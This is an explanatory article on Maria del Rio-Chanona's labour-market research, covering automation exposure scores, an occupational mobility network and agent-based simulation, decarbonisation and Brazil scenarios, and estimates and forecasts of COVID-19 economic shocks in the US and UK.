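# Maria del Rio-Chanona's research on labour markets, automation and generative AI

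## Who is Maria del Rio-Chanona, and what question connects her work?

R. Maria del Rio-Chanona is a Mexican computer scientist at University College London (UCL) who studies what happens to workers when technology, a pandemic or climate policy changes the kinds of labour that employers want. She works mainly with network science and computer simulation, using large datasets on occupations and how people move between them. She does nearly all of her research with co-authors and has worked with some of them for years, especially the economist Penny Mealy and J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist who turned to economics.

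Her first degree was in physics, at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). She then studied how financial trouble spreads around the world through overlapping networks, as a research intern at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In a 2019 interview on the Santa Fe Institute's podcast *Complexity* (*R. Maria del-Rio Chanona on Modeling Labor Markets & Tech Unemployment*), she recalled googling "physicist economists" and finding Farmer, who became her doctoral supervisor at Oxford. She did her doctorate in mathematics, in the complexity economics group at the Institute for New Economic Thinking at the Oxford Martin School (INET Oxford). Complexity economists treat an economy as many different people and firms whose interactions keep changing it.

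She was a postdoctoral fellow at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna from June 2021 to October 2023, and from December 2021 she also held a fellowship at the Harvard Kennedy School's Growth Lab. She then moved to UCL. According to INET Oxford, she has also worked alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO).

Three of her main studies date from her Oxford years: a 2018 paper on which occupations resemble each other, the 2020 estimates of which industries and jobs COVID-19 would hit, and a model, published in January 2021, of how workers displaced by automation change occupation. Her research on ChatGPT came later. Her September 2024 paper on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, written with Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, lists her affiliations as UCL, Cambridge's Bennett Institute and Vienna. INET Oxford includes it among her publications,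 so readers could mistake it for an Oxford study. She has kept publishing with Farmer's group, on jobs in a decarbonising US power sector and, in October 2026, on skill mismatches in Brazil.

Across these subjects, she asks who is hurt when a shock changes the demand for particular kinds of work, and where those people can go. When she began her doctorate, other researchers had already done a good deal of work on who is hurt, but far fewer had tried to answer where they can go.

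### Scoring occupations

Researchers usually address the first half of the question by giving each occupation an exposure score, which estimates how far a technology could do or change the occupation's tasks. The score does not forecast job losses. Frey and Osborne (2013) produced the best-known early scores in *The Future of Employment*, using O*NET, a US database that describes each occupation by its tasks, skills and work activities.

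Frey and Osborne first read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers and judged whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do each job, given enough data. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought all of its tasks could be automated, and a 0 otherwise.

To extend these judgements, Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET variables that represented things machines did badly at the time. Three concerned perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces), two concerned creativity (originality, knowledge of the fine arts) and four concerned social intelligence (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others). O*NET rates most of these by level. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is a low-level example and open-heart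 surgery is a high-level one. They then trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical algorithm, on the 70 cases to find which combinations of ratings went with a label of 1. The classifier estimates a hidden "automatability" value *f* for an occupation and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−f), so a value of zero means 50% and a high value means close to 100%. Frey and Osborne applied it to all 702 occupations they had data for, including the original 70, because they expected some of their own labels to be wrong.

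About 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability above 0.7, which they classed as high risk and as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they were not trying to forecast how the mix of occupations would change.

Frey and Osborne repeatedly trained the algorithm on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. It scored about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the test compares the algorithm with the researchers' own labels, so it shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern in the nine variables without showing whether the experts were right about what machines could do.

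In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) started with work activities instead of whole jobs. To measure an activity's "suitability for machine learning", they had raters recruited through a crowdsourcing platform mark 23 statements about it from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The raters covered 2,069 O*NET work activities, which the researchers combined into scores for 964 occupations. Occupations scored similarly, from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.90 for concierges on the five-point scale, but the tasks within a single occupation varied a lot. Few if any occupations consisted entirely of suitable tasks. The researchers concluded that the debate should shift from replacing whole occupations to redesigning jobs.

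How exposed an occupation looks depends on the method used to score it, and even more on the technology considered. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review she wrote mostly with ILO economists, puts several sets of scores on a common list of US occupations and compares them with wages. Frey and Osborne's probabilities have a correlation of −0.56 with log median pay, so low-paid occupations tend to look more exposed. The correlation is close to zero (−0.07) for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' measure, and +0.42 for a 2024 score by Eloundou and colleagues, who asked which tasks language models could speed up. Well-paid occupations therefore tend to look more exposed on the score made about a decade later, partly because generative AI now does creative work, which Frey and Osborne treated as a barrier to automation.

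### What a score leaves out

Even a score that rated the technology accurately would leave out most of the economic factors that affect whether employers adopt it, most obviously cost. In the 2019 interview, del Rio-Chanona gave the example that engineers might be able to build a robot waiter, but a restaurant might still find it cheaper to pay a person. Law, ethics and custom also affect adoption, and they differ between countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged most of this in their paper, where they described their measure as one of technical feasibility.

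Demand is harder to account for because it can reverse automation's effect on employment. If automation makes a product cheaper and customers buy much more of it, employment in the trade can rise even though machines do more of each job. New tasks and occupations may also appear. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that firms often change the whole work process to use a new technology, which eliminates some of the tasks that researchers scored. I would not expect a task list to capture this kind of reorganisation.

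They also found no agreement on what a high score means. It might mean that the occupation will disappear, that its workers will need retraining, or that they will do the same job with better tools.

Automation risk scores leave out which jobs workers can move to next, and this omission shaped del Rio-Chanona's own research. *Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) opens by comparing a statistical technician with a childcare worker. Frey and Osborne rate the technician as more likely to lose work to software. Yet the technician may have skills that lead to several growing occupations, while people displaced from other occupations may be able to move into childcare and compete for jobs there. The childcare worker could therefore face the greater risk of unemployment, which can't be seen from a score calculated for each occupation separately.

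### Which jobs are close to each other?

Researchers need a measure of distance between occupations to study which job a worker might move to next. Mealy, del Rio-Chanona and Farmer built one from what people do at work in *What You Do at Work Matters*, a working paper dated March 2018. Del Rio-Chanona has credited Mealy with the idea and with leading the work on the paper.

O*NET lists 332 work activities at a middle level of detail, such as "research healthcare issues", and records which occupations involve each. To measure how similar two occupations are, Mealy and colleagues added up the activities the two share, counting an activity found in *n* occupations as 1/*n* so that rare activities count more. They then divided the sum by the number of activities in whichever occupation has the longer list. This keeps an occupation with a very long list from seeming close to everything (engineering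 technicians have 78 activities, medical transcriptionists 5). For example, two hypothetical occupations with 10 and 20 activities might share four, one found in only 5 occupations and the other three in 100 each. The sum would be 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.23, almost all of it from the rare activity, and the similarity would be 0.23/20, or 0.0115.

They then checked the measure against the job changes people had made. The US Current Population Survey interviews around 60,000 households a month and returns to the same ones, so it picks up changes of occupation. For January 2010 to January 2017, the team calculated the share of people leaving each occupation who went to each other one. These shares had a correlation of 0.301 with similarity, so people do tend to move to jobs with similar activities. The measure also did better than O*NET's own list of ten suggested alternatives for each occupation, even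 when the team limited it to ten matches for a fair comparison. Ratings of skills, knowledge and abilities explained almost nothing about which occupations people moved to.

A correlation of 0.301 still accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Pay, education, location and the supply of vacancies all affect where people go. The paper's regressions give an idea of how much vacancies might matter, because big occupations hire more people, whatever those people did before. With controls for broad job family, similarity alone explained 9.4% of the variation in moves, and the number of people employed in the two occupations explained 11.1%. Similarity, employment, pay and education together explained 20.1%.

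The team also drew the similarities as a network, the "Job Space", and coloured the occupations by Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities. High-risk and low-risk occupations sat in largely separate regions, which suggests that a worker leaving a risky job would find that most similar jobs were risky too. Workers in pollution-intensive occupations looked better placed, because a number of cleaner occupations were similar to theirs. Mealy and colleagues called this a cursory view, but del Rio-Chanona said in the interview that such "red alerts" led directly to the mobility model.

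The 2025 review used the same method with newer exposure scores and found that the most exposed groups were now management, office support, and business and finance, which are in the middle of the network. Their position could help workers in these groups, because they have many neighbouring occupations to try, but job losses there could also block routes that workers from other occupations use. We can't tell from the network which to expect, because it doesn't include vacancies or competing applicants.

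### Following the adjustment step by step

Counting vacancies and rivals requires a model that follows events in order. Most economic models instead solve for an equilibrium, a state in which (in the simplest case) supply equals demand. The economist writes equations for how people and firms behave, usually assuming they do the best they can for themselves. To study a shock, the economist solves the equations before and after it and compares the results. Someone who loses a job may spend several years of working life between those two points, and del Rio-Chanona complained in the interview that the standard approach means "focusing on the end rather than on the trajectory".

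An out-of-equilibrium model computes each period from the one before. Suppose employers want fewer clerks and more nurses. In the first month they lay off some clerks, who apply for whatever jobs are open to them. Some find work, others face too many competitors, and nursing posts stay empty because few clerks can fill them. The second month starts from that situation, and the model doesn't require the supply of workers to match demand. An agent-based model does this with many individuals, each with its own characteristics and a few simple rules to follow. Unemployment is then the count of those without work. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, give the example of a household that follows a rule of thumb, adjusting its spending to recent changes in its income, instead of calculating the best amount to spend.

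Such models are therefore appealing for periods of rapid change. In a lockdown or a fast wave of automation, the economy may spend years away from any resting point, and the harm occurs during those years. Del Rio-Chanona, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Efficiency*, argue that the models are especially useful when job disruption is heavy, because a government can test a policy in simulation before adopting it.

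Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona acknowledge that the approach has drawbacks. Equilibrium models are often transparent enough to solve on paper, and their common framework limits how much a modeller can make up. The people in them also reconsider their choices when conditions change, whereas the rules of thumb in agent-based models are taken from the past and may fail in a new situation. Agent-based models also allow so many choices of rule that the results can look arbitrary, and the early ones were often thought experiments with little connection to real economies. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona's remedy is to start the simulated people and firms from real records, compare the output with real time series, and drop the assumptions that do not improve the match.

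That remedy works only where good records exist, which is largely why her early studies concern the United States. "Ironically, I'm a Mexican studying the labor market for the US," she said in 2019, adding that she would like to do the same for Mexico and the rest of Latin America.

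## How does the ability to change occupation affect who loses from automation?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues built their 2021 agent-based model of the US labour market to estimate how much childcare workers and others lose when displaced people compete for their jobs.

The model starts from an occupational mobility network of 464 occupations. Each link has a weight, A_ij, which is the chance that someone changing jobs goes from occupation *i* to occupation *j*. The team took these chances from the same 2010–2017 survey data as Mealy and colleagues. Many people change employer but stay in the same occupation, so every occupation also has a link to itself. *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019), the preprint of the study, sets the weight of this link at 0.55 for every occupation, so that about 19% of simulated workers change occupation each year,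 in line with earlier US estimates.

### One round of the simulation

With the preprint's settings, each round lasts 6.75 weeks. During a round, about 1.6% of workers lose their jobs at random, and employers open new vacancies equal to 1.2% of the people they employ. This ordinary turnover happens at the same rate in every occupation.

Employers also adjust towards target labour demand, which is the number of jobs they want in an occupation. The researchers set this target from outside the model. Employers compare it with the occupation's current workers plus its vacancies. If that total is above the target, they dismiss workers equal to about 16% of the excess in each round. If it is below the target, they open vacancies for about 16% of the shortfall. If an occupation has 1,000 workers, 50 vacancies and a target of 950, the excess is 100. About 16 people then lose their jobs because of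 the adjustment and another 16 through ordinary turnover, while employers still open about 12 vacancies.

Each unemployed worker then sends exactly one application. The probability that someone who last worked in occupation *i* applies to occupation *j* is

q_ij = v_j A_ij / Σ_l (v_l A_il)

where v_j is the number of vacancies in occupation *j* and the sum runs over all occupations. Suppose a clerk has links of 0.5 to clerical work, 0.4 to sales and 0.1 to warehouse work, and these occupations have 2, 10 and 50 vacancies. Multiplying links by vacancies gives 1, 4 and 5, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The clerk will most likely apply to a warehouse, although clerks seldom go there, because that is where the openings are. But if the survey had recorded no clerk moving into warehouse work, the link would be zero and no number of vacancies would make the clerk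 apply.

Employers fill each vacancy by picking one of its applicants at random, if it has any. Because workers don't coordinate, some vacancies attract several applicants and others none. When *s* applications are spread at random across *v* vacancies, the expected number of hires is about v(1 − e^(−s/v)). With 100 applications and 100 vacancies, about 63 people are hired, which leaves about 37 people unemployed and 37 vacancies open.

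The random choice of applicant also means that experience gives no advantage once someone has applied. A childcare worker with twenty years' experience and a former office worker have the same chance of getting a childcare job that they both apply for. Real employers probably favour the experienced applicant, so the model may exaggerate how much newcomers harm the people already in an occupation.

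### Fitting the model to the Beveridge curve

The team chose several of these settings by matching the Beveridge curve, which plots the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate. In a recession the economy moves down the curve, towards fewer vacancies and more unemployment, and in a recovery it moves back up. Unemployment tends to be higher in the recovery than it was at the same vacancy rate in the recession, so the points trace an anticlockwise loop.

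The team imitated a business cycle by making total target demand rise and fall in a smooth wave. They then searched for the turnover rates, round length and wave size that made the model's loop overlap most with the US loop after December 2007.

Economists have often blamed the loop on a hiring process that works less well after recessions. The model produces the loop without any such change, which supports the rival view that the business cycle alone can cause it. But this support is limited, because the team chose the model's random rates of job loss and new vacancies to fit an anticlockwise loop. In the preprint, the loop runs anticlockwise when the rate of job loss is the higher of the two, and clockwise when the team swaps the rates. The result therefore shows that the business cycle could explain the loop, but not that it does.

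The fit is also weak evidence about individual occupations, because the curve contains only two economy-wide rates. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledged that they might be overfitting, or tuning the model too closely to one set of data. When they estimated the turnover rates by a method that didn't use the curve, the exact numbers changed but the overall pattern across occupations held. In the preprint, halving or doubling the speed at which employers adjust to their targets also made little difference to the pattern.

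### Automation on the Frey and Osborne scores

To simulate automation, the team needed a new target number of jobs for every occupation. They treated Frey and Osborne's probability of automation as the share of an occupation's working hours that machines take over, then shortened everyone's working week so that the total number of jobs stayed the same. In an economy with two occupations of 100 people each and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, automation would leave 20% of the hours in the first and 80% in the second. Sharing those hours equally among the 200 workers would halve the working week and make 40 jobs in the first occupation and 160 in the second, so 60 people would have to change occupation.

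The targets follow an S-shaped curve over 30 years, with most of the change happening within about ten years. The team ran the scenario on the observed mobility network and on a complete network, where a worker can move equally easily to any occupation.

| | Observed network | Complete network |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before automation | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Peak unemployment | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Long-term unemployment before automation | 2.1% | 1.0% |
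| Peak long-term unemployment | 2.6% | almost unchanged |

Limits on mobility raise unemployment by 29% even before automation. Automation then adds 1.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate on the observed network and 0.6 on the complete one. The total number of jobs employers want to fill never falls, so the increase comes from job seekers and vacancies being in different occupations.

After the transition, unemployment settles at about 5.1%, slightly lower than at the start. According to the team, this is because more of the jobs are now in occupations that workers can move between easily. When they shuffled the automation scores at random among occupations, the improvement disappeared. Anyone who compared only the start and the finish would miss a decade of higher unemployment. In the review chapter *Beyond Efficiency*, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue more generally that labour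 economists, who have traditionally concentrated on how efficient a labour market is, should also examine its resilience, meaning how it copes with disruption.

Results for individual occupations vary more. Occupations with the same score have the same percentage change in unemployment on the complete network, but on the observed network unemployment can rise in one and fall in another. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have a score of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by 17% among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily into growing occupations. These changes are relative to each occupation's own rate, so a 21% rise would take a rate of 2% to about 2.4%.

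Long-term unemployment falls for statistical technicians even though they score above 0.6, and rises for childcare workers even though they score below 0.2. Electricians, who also score below 0.2, show how unemployment can rise in a low-scoring occupation. In the preprint, their unemployment falls at first because employers want more electricians, then rises as people displaced from neighbouring occupations apply for the vacancies.

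Exposure still matters a great deal. In the preprint's results, the occupations with the largest increases in long-term unemployment all have high exposure scores. Among machine tool setters, who score 0.90, long-term unemployment roughly quadruples. But the size of the increase is hard to predict from the score. Data entry keyers and insurance underwriters both score 0.99, yet long-term unemployment rises by 73% for the keyers and 168% for the underwriters.

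Mobility also tends to further disadvantage low-paid workers in this scenario. Low-paid occupations were more likely to do worse on the observed network than on the complete one, while almost all high-paid occupations did better.

### The same model with different scores

The results are very different in the second scenario, which uses Brynjolfsson and colleagues' scores for suitability for machine learning. Total unemployment doesn't noticeably change, and the effects of the network aren't significantly correlated with wages.

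This is because these scores are so alike. Divided by five to fit a scale from 0 to 1, they run only from about 0.56 to 0.78, so most occupations lose a similar share of their hours. Once the model has shortened the working week for everyone, the number of jobs in each occupation is close to what it was. Even if machines took over 90% of the hours in every occupation, the targets would not move and the model would show no extra unemployment. Unemployment rises in this model when automation falls unevenly across occupations, and the total amount of work that machines do has no effect of its own.

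Occupations with the same score can still have different outcomes. In the preprint, machinists and avionics technicians both score 0.70, but long-term unemployment rises slightly for machinists and falls by more than 20% for avionics technicians. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues concluded that retraining would help machinists more.

Together, the two scenarios support the claim that workers with equal exposure can have unequal prospects. The results that automation raises unemployment and that restricted mobility makes it worse for the low-paid both depend on Frey and Osborne's scores, so neither supports a general claim about automation. Neither scenario represents generative AI, for which more recent scores tend to be higher in well-paid occupations.

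### How much do the assumptions matter?

The most important assumption is probably that the number of jobs stays constant. The team defended it by pointing out that working hours have fallen substantially over the long run while unemployment has shown no trend. That is a reasonable description of the past century, but employers who automate half of a job over ten years might cut staff instead of hours. In the preprint, the team also tried a 5% rise and a 5% fall in total labour demand. The fall increased unemployment across occupations, including many with low automation scores that had been fairly well protected.

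The researchers acknowledged that they also simplified by treating each exposure score as the share of hours that employers will automate. A score of 0.72 is a probability, and the real share could be far lower than 72%. But if some exposed occupations disappeared and others survived intact, the change would be more uneven than in the simulation and could cause more mismatch.

The model leaves out wages. If nursing posts stayed empty, hospitals might raise pay to attract more applicants, and displaced clerks might accept lower pay to get back into work. Both responses could reduce unemployment, although clerks who took lower pay would still lose from automation. The team left wages out partly because including them would have required public data on vacancies by occupation, which did not exist. They also assumed that workers could move anywhere in the country for a job, which lowers the model's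 estimate of unemployment.

The network stays fixed, although automation may change which moves are possible. In *Automation Will Set Occupational Mobility Free*, Lee, Jeong and Lee (2024) argue that machines replace skills rather than occupations, and that an occupation can become easier to enter when it no longer requires a specialised skill. They linked US occupations by how many of 120 O*NET skills, abilities and areas of knowledge they share. They then removed these one at a time, starting with those most strongly associated with high Frey and Osborne scores, and redrew the network after each removal. Separate groups of occupations gradually joined into one large connected group.

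If that is right, a network from 2010–2017 would overstate the barriers workers face later. But Lee and colleagues simulated which moves would become possible and did not observe people making them. Easier entry into an occupation also brings more competitors, which is what harms childcare workers in the 2021 model. A fair test would have to let the network change and also account for competing applicants.

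The team also did not test the model's occupation-level results against actual unemployment. The preprint reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and observed moves, but the observed moves were an input to the model, so a close match is expected. The researchers suggested calibrating the model on how employment in each occupation changed in past recessions. Until someone does this, the figures for dispatchers or electricians are best read as illustrations of a mechanism.

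### Retraining as new links

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues model retraining as a new link between two occupations in the network. They looked for pairs of occupations that share work activities, where automation had substantially raised long-term unemployment in one and lowered it in the other. When they linked these pairs and reran the simulation, the new links reduced some of the harm.

This makes sense because a course is most useful when it leads to an occupation with vacancies and few other applicants. A programme aimed at everyone with a high automation score would include pharmacy aides, who do well in the simulation without it, and leave out childcare workers. But in the model a new link is free and nobody drops out of a course. The team also chose the links after seeing which occupations had gained and lost, whereas a government would have to predict this.

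### From automation to climate policy

Researchers can use the same mobility network to study any change in labour demand. In *Employment dynamics in a rapid decarbonization of the power sector*, Bücker, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023) applied it to a scenario in which the US power sector is 95% decarbonised by 2035. They fed the scenario's spending on equipment, running costs and fuel into an input-output model, which tracks what industries buy from one another. This gave them yearly labour demand for 82 industries and 539 occupations. They then used the network to find groups of neighbouring occupations where demand rises together, which makes it hard for employers to recruit from similar jobs, or falls together, which leaves displaced workers without their usual alternatives.

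By 2034, growing industries need about 634,000 more workers than they would without new policies, and shrinking industries need 52,000 fewer. Once most of the new plants and equipment are in place, demand drops until about 2038 and settles at about 117,000 jobs above the no-new-policy level. Someone who retrains for the construction boom could therefore need another occupation a few years later. Demand barely changes for 423 of the 539 occupations, which account for 88% of US employment.

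In the team's sensitivity checks, the net gain at the peak ranged from 450,000 to 800,000 jobs. They also compared their estimates with those of other models, which is useful but can't show whether any of the forecasts is correct. The final version, *Employment dynamics in a rapid decarbonization of the US power sector* (*Joule*, 2025), describes the overall effect as modest by the standards of the US labour market, especially if exports of clean energy technology offset the later decline. A coal town could still have severe losses that don't appear in the national figures, because the model has no regions.

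In *Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil*, Berryman, Bücker and colleagues (2025) extended the 2021 model to 409 occupations in 16 regions of Brazil. They built the network from formal employment records for 2011–2019 and simulated 2018 to 2030 under two scenarios, one with faster productivity growth in manufacturing and the other with faster growth in agriculture. A separate economic model supplied the labour demand for each scenario.

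Agricultural workers lose most in both scenarios. Their average unemployment rate is 1.94 percentage points higher in the manufacturing scenario and 4.07 points higher in the agricultural one than in a baseline without the extra productivity growth. Higher farm productivity hurts farm workers because employers need fewer of them and they can move into few other jobs. Unemployment falls in both scenarios for scientists, artists and other professionals, and more vacancies in these occupations stay open for at least six months.

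Berryman and colleagues judged the manufacturing path better for workers overall, partly because unemployment rises in 53% of the combinations of occupation and region, against 59% on the agricultural path. However, the combinations where unemployment rises contain slightly more of the workers on the manufacturing path, 60% against 56%, although the worst increases are smaller.

Unemployment here also depends on an occupation's position in the network. In São Paulo, demand for textile workers and for clothing machinists falls by a similar amount, but only the machinists have noticeably higher unemployment, because demand is also falling in many of the jobs they could move to. Occupation accounts for 43–46% of the variation in unemployment outcomes and region for very little, but the scenarios raise productivity equally in every region, so this doesn't show that location is unimportant.

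The researchers did not check the simulated unemployment rates against recorded ones. Their employment records also cover only formal jobs, about 67% of the labour force, and under-represent farm and service workers, many of whom work informally. The results are therefore least certain for agricultural workers, the group most in need of help according to the simulation.

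## How were the economic shocks of COVID-19 estimated, and how accurate were they?

The automation simulations cover decades, so nobody can yet compare them with what happened, but predictions about the pandemic could be tested much sooner. In *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (April 2020), del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues predicted how much work and output the United States would lose in each industry and occupation.

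Del Rio-Chanona and her coauthors estimated only first-order shocks, meaning the immediate loss of supply or demand before it spreads through supply chains and incomes. When a restaurant closes, its own lost sales are part of the first-order shock. Its fish supplier and the shops where its waiters spent their wages lose sales later, and estimating those losses requires a separate model.

### From work activities to lost output

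The team first estimated the supply shock. Four of the authors separately judged whether people could do each of the 332 O*NET work activities at home, and an activity counted if at least three of them said yes. An occupation's Remote Labour Index is the share of its activities that counted (it is unrelated to the 2025 Remote Labor Index, a benchmark for AI agents). Credit analysts and tax preparers score 1, while locksmiths and wind turbine technicians score 0. The team then averaged the scores over each industry's workforce to get an index for the industry.

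People who can't work from home may keep working if the government lets their workplace stay open. The US government had not issued a definitive list of essential industries, so the team used Italy's list of 22 March 2020. Italy was among the first countries to produce such a list, and it included industry codes that the team could match to American ones. They did some of the matching by hand and corrected results that looked wrong, for example by reclassifying grocery stores and funeral services as essential and sightseeing transport as non-essential. They estimated that 64% of US workers were in essential industries.

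For each industry, they combined the two measures as

supply shock = −(1 − e)(1 − r)

where e is the essential share of the industry and r is its Remote Labour Index. If half of an industry is essential and people can do 40% of its work at home, the industry loses 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of its supply. Multiplying in this way assumes that work is no more or less likely to be essential because people can do it at home. The team defended the assumption by showing that the two measures are almost uncorrelated across industries (0.03). Across occupations the correlation is 0.30, so the occupation results depend more heavily on it.

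For demand, the team used estimates that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, made in 2006 for a severe influenza pandemic. In that scenario, about 90 million Americans catch the disease and more than 2 million die. Demand falls by 80% for restaurants, hotels, arts and recreation, by 67% for transport and by 10% for manufacturing and retail. It stays the same for finance and education and rises by 15% for health care. The CBO called these figures "extremely rough" and based them loosely on Hong Kong's experience with SARS.

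An industry can't sell more than it produces or more than customers want, so its total shock is the larger of its supply and demand shocks. In the example above, where supply falls by 30%, a 10% fall in demand leaves the total shock at 30%, while an 80% fall in demand raises it to 80%.

These are the preprint's figures for four industries, with the total worked out by the same rule:

| Industry | Supply | Demand | Total |
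|---|---|---|---|
| Air transport | 0% | −67% | −67% |
| Primary metal manufacturing | −73% | −10% | −73% |
| Food manufacturing | 0% | −10% | −10% |
| Restaurants and bars | −64% | −80% | −80% |

Airlines could still operate, but few people wanted to fly. Metal producers kept most of their customers, but they were not classed as essential and their workers could do little from home. Restaurants had both problems, so letting them reopen would not have helped much while customers stayed away.

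In the final version, published in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that the shocks threatened around 20% of US GDP, 23% of jobs and 16% of wage income. The preprint's estimates were 22%, 24% and 17%. The share of wages is smaller than the share of jobs because the workers at risk earned less than average.

The preprint is inconsistent about how much more vulnerable low-paid workers were. In its results table, 42% of jobs in the lowest-paid quarter of the workforce are vulnerable, compared with 7% in the highest-paid quarter, but its introduction gives 38% and 6%. Either way, low-paid workers were about six times as likely to be at risk. The team noted in a VoxEU column that airline pilots were perhaps the only well-paid occupation facing a serious loss. Janitors, cleaners and personal care aides were less likely to lose their jobs but more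 likely to catch the virus at work.

### Where the estimates could go wrong

The home-working ratings were personal judgements. The results stayed fairly similar when the team counted activities as possible from home if only two of the four raters had approved them, but this check can't catch errors that all four made. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the ratings and their code online, so others can substitute their own ratings.

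Some scores are too high. Retail salespersons score 0.63 on the index and estate agents 0.7, but the team named both as occupations that people can't do remotely. One likely reason is that the index counts every activity equally, however much of the day it takes up. Another is that it treats activities as separable, although a salesperson who can handle records at home still can't serve anyone in the shop. The list of essential industries also has some odd results. Road haulage is rated entirely non-essential, with a 68% supply loss, while rail and air transport are rated fully essential.

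The team also assumed that output falls in proportion to the work that people can't do. They gave the counterexample of a steel plant that makes no steel when its steelworkers can't come in, even if its accountants can work from home. For this reason they described their estimates as an approximate lower bound on the first-order shocks. Calling them a lower bound seems too confident, since misclassifying hauliers as non-essential makes the estimated loss too large.

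Another problem with the occupation results is that the preprint averages an occupation's supply and demand shocks over all the industries that employ it before taking the worse of the two. This can understate the loss. Suppose nobody in an occupation can work from home. Half of its workers are in a closed industry with normal demand, and the other half are in an essential industry where demand has fallen by 60%. The average supply loss is 50% and the average demand loss is 30%, so the formula gives 50%. But all of the first half and 60% of the second half have no work, which is 80% of the occupation.

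In the column for VoxEU, the team compared its prediction of 24% with early job losses. About 6 million Americans had lost their jobs when the team made the prediction, and about 30 million, or roughly 21% of workers, had lost them by the end of April. The two percentages are encouragingly close, but they measure different things. The prediction covers work that could not go ahead, whether or not employers kept paying people, and leaves out the later job losses that the team expected to follow.

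### Following the shocks through the UK economy

*Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022) estimated those later losses using a model of the UK that advances one day at a time. Del Rio-Chanona was one of the five authors. The original forecast used the shocks from the US study. In the model, a single firm represents each of 55 industries and a single household represents all consumers. It has no individual workers, although Farmer describes it as an agent-based model in the Complexity Science Hub's *Predicting the economic downturn during the pandemic*.

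The model starts in a steady state where supply equals demand, and then the lockdown hits. Each day, firms hire or dismiss workers depending on whether they had too few or too many the day before. The household decides what to buy, and industries order supplies from one another. Industries then produce as much as their workers and materials allow. If an industry can't fill all its orders, it fills the same share of each. Finally, firms update their inventories and pay their workers, whose lower income reduces spending on later days.

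Stocks of inputs delay shortages. An industry orders enough of each input to meet the previous day's demand, plus a fraction of any gap between its actual and target stock. For example, a steelmaker might normally use 20 tonnes of ore a day and have 200 tonnes in stock, against a target of 300. If it makes up a tenth of the gap each day, it orders 20 + 10 = 30 tonnes. If demand for steel halves, it orders 10 + 10 = 20 tonnes. Orders for ore therefore fall too, but restocking makes the drop smaller for a while.

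Pichler and colleagues also had to decide how to model what happens when an input runs out. In the strictest standard approach, every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so a shortage of any input cuts output in proportion. Steel companies buy restaurant meals for canteens and for entertaining clients, so under this approach closing restaurants would stop steel production. More flexible approaches can allow too much substitution, such as letting a steelmaker replace iron with energy or even with restaurant meals.

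The researchers asked the data company IHS Markit to survey 30 industry analysts about which inputs each industry could do without for two months. The analysts scored an input 1 if it was critical, 0 if not and 0.5 if in between. In the model, a steelmaker must stop without iron but can continue without management consultants. Unlike first-order estimates, the model can also show total output falling when only a few industries reopen, because they compete for scarce inputs with industries that were already running.

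### How good was the forecast?

In results released on 21 May 2020, Pichler and colleagues forecast that UK GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The Office for National Statistics first estimated the fall at 22.1%. The Bank of England had forecast roughly 30%. The median forecast from a group of institutions and financial firms was 16.6%, but this measured the fall from the first quarter of 2020, when GDP had already dropped by about 2%. Measured from the last quarter of 2019, like the other figures, it comes to about 18%.

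The model beat well-resourced competitors, and its forecast came before the official figure existed, so nobody could have tuned it to the answer. But the quarter was more than half over by 21 May, and the lockdown had begun in March. The forecast also relied on a reopening scenario that happened to be very close to what the government chose.

The original forecast was less accurate for individual industries, with an average error of 13.5 percentage points, which is large given that the whole economy shrank by 22%. The forecast for the whole economy was accurate because industries that did better than predicted offset those that did worse. In the revised model, the average error is 11.8 points, and the correlation between predicted and actual falls in output, weighted by industry size, is 0.75. But the researchers made those revisions after they knew the outcome, so only the original error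 shows how well they predicted it. Even the revised model does badly on vehicle manufacturing and air transport, which Pichler and colleagues attribute to peculiarities of those industries.

To check whether the team had simply been lucky, *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reran the model with different shocks and different rules for missing inputs. The modelled economy collapsed almost completely when shocks were severe and industries needed their inputs in fixed proportions, while mild shocks and easy substitution produced far too small a recession. Several combinations between these extremes came close to the real fall in GDP, and the original one predicted the total fall about as well as any the team could find with hindsight.

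This is more reassuring about the forecast than about the explanation behind it. If harsher shocks with looser recipes give the same GDP figure as gentler shocks with tighter ones, we can't tell from the figure which account of the economy is right. At least one input was wrong in direction as well as size, because the CBO had expected health care spending to rise and it fell. The CBO's estimates also hadn't allowed for the rise in grocery sales.

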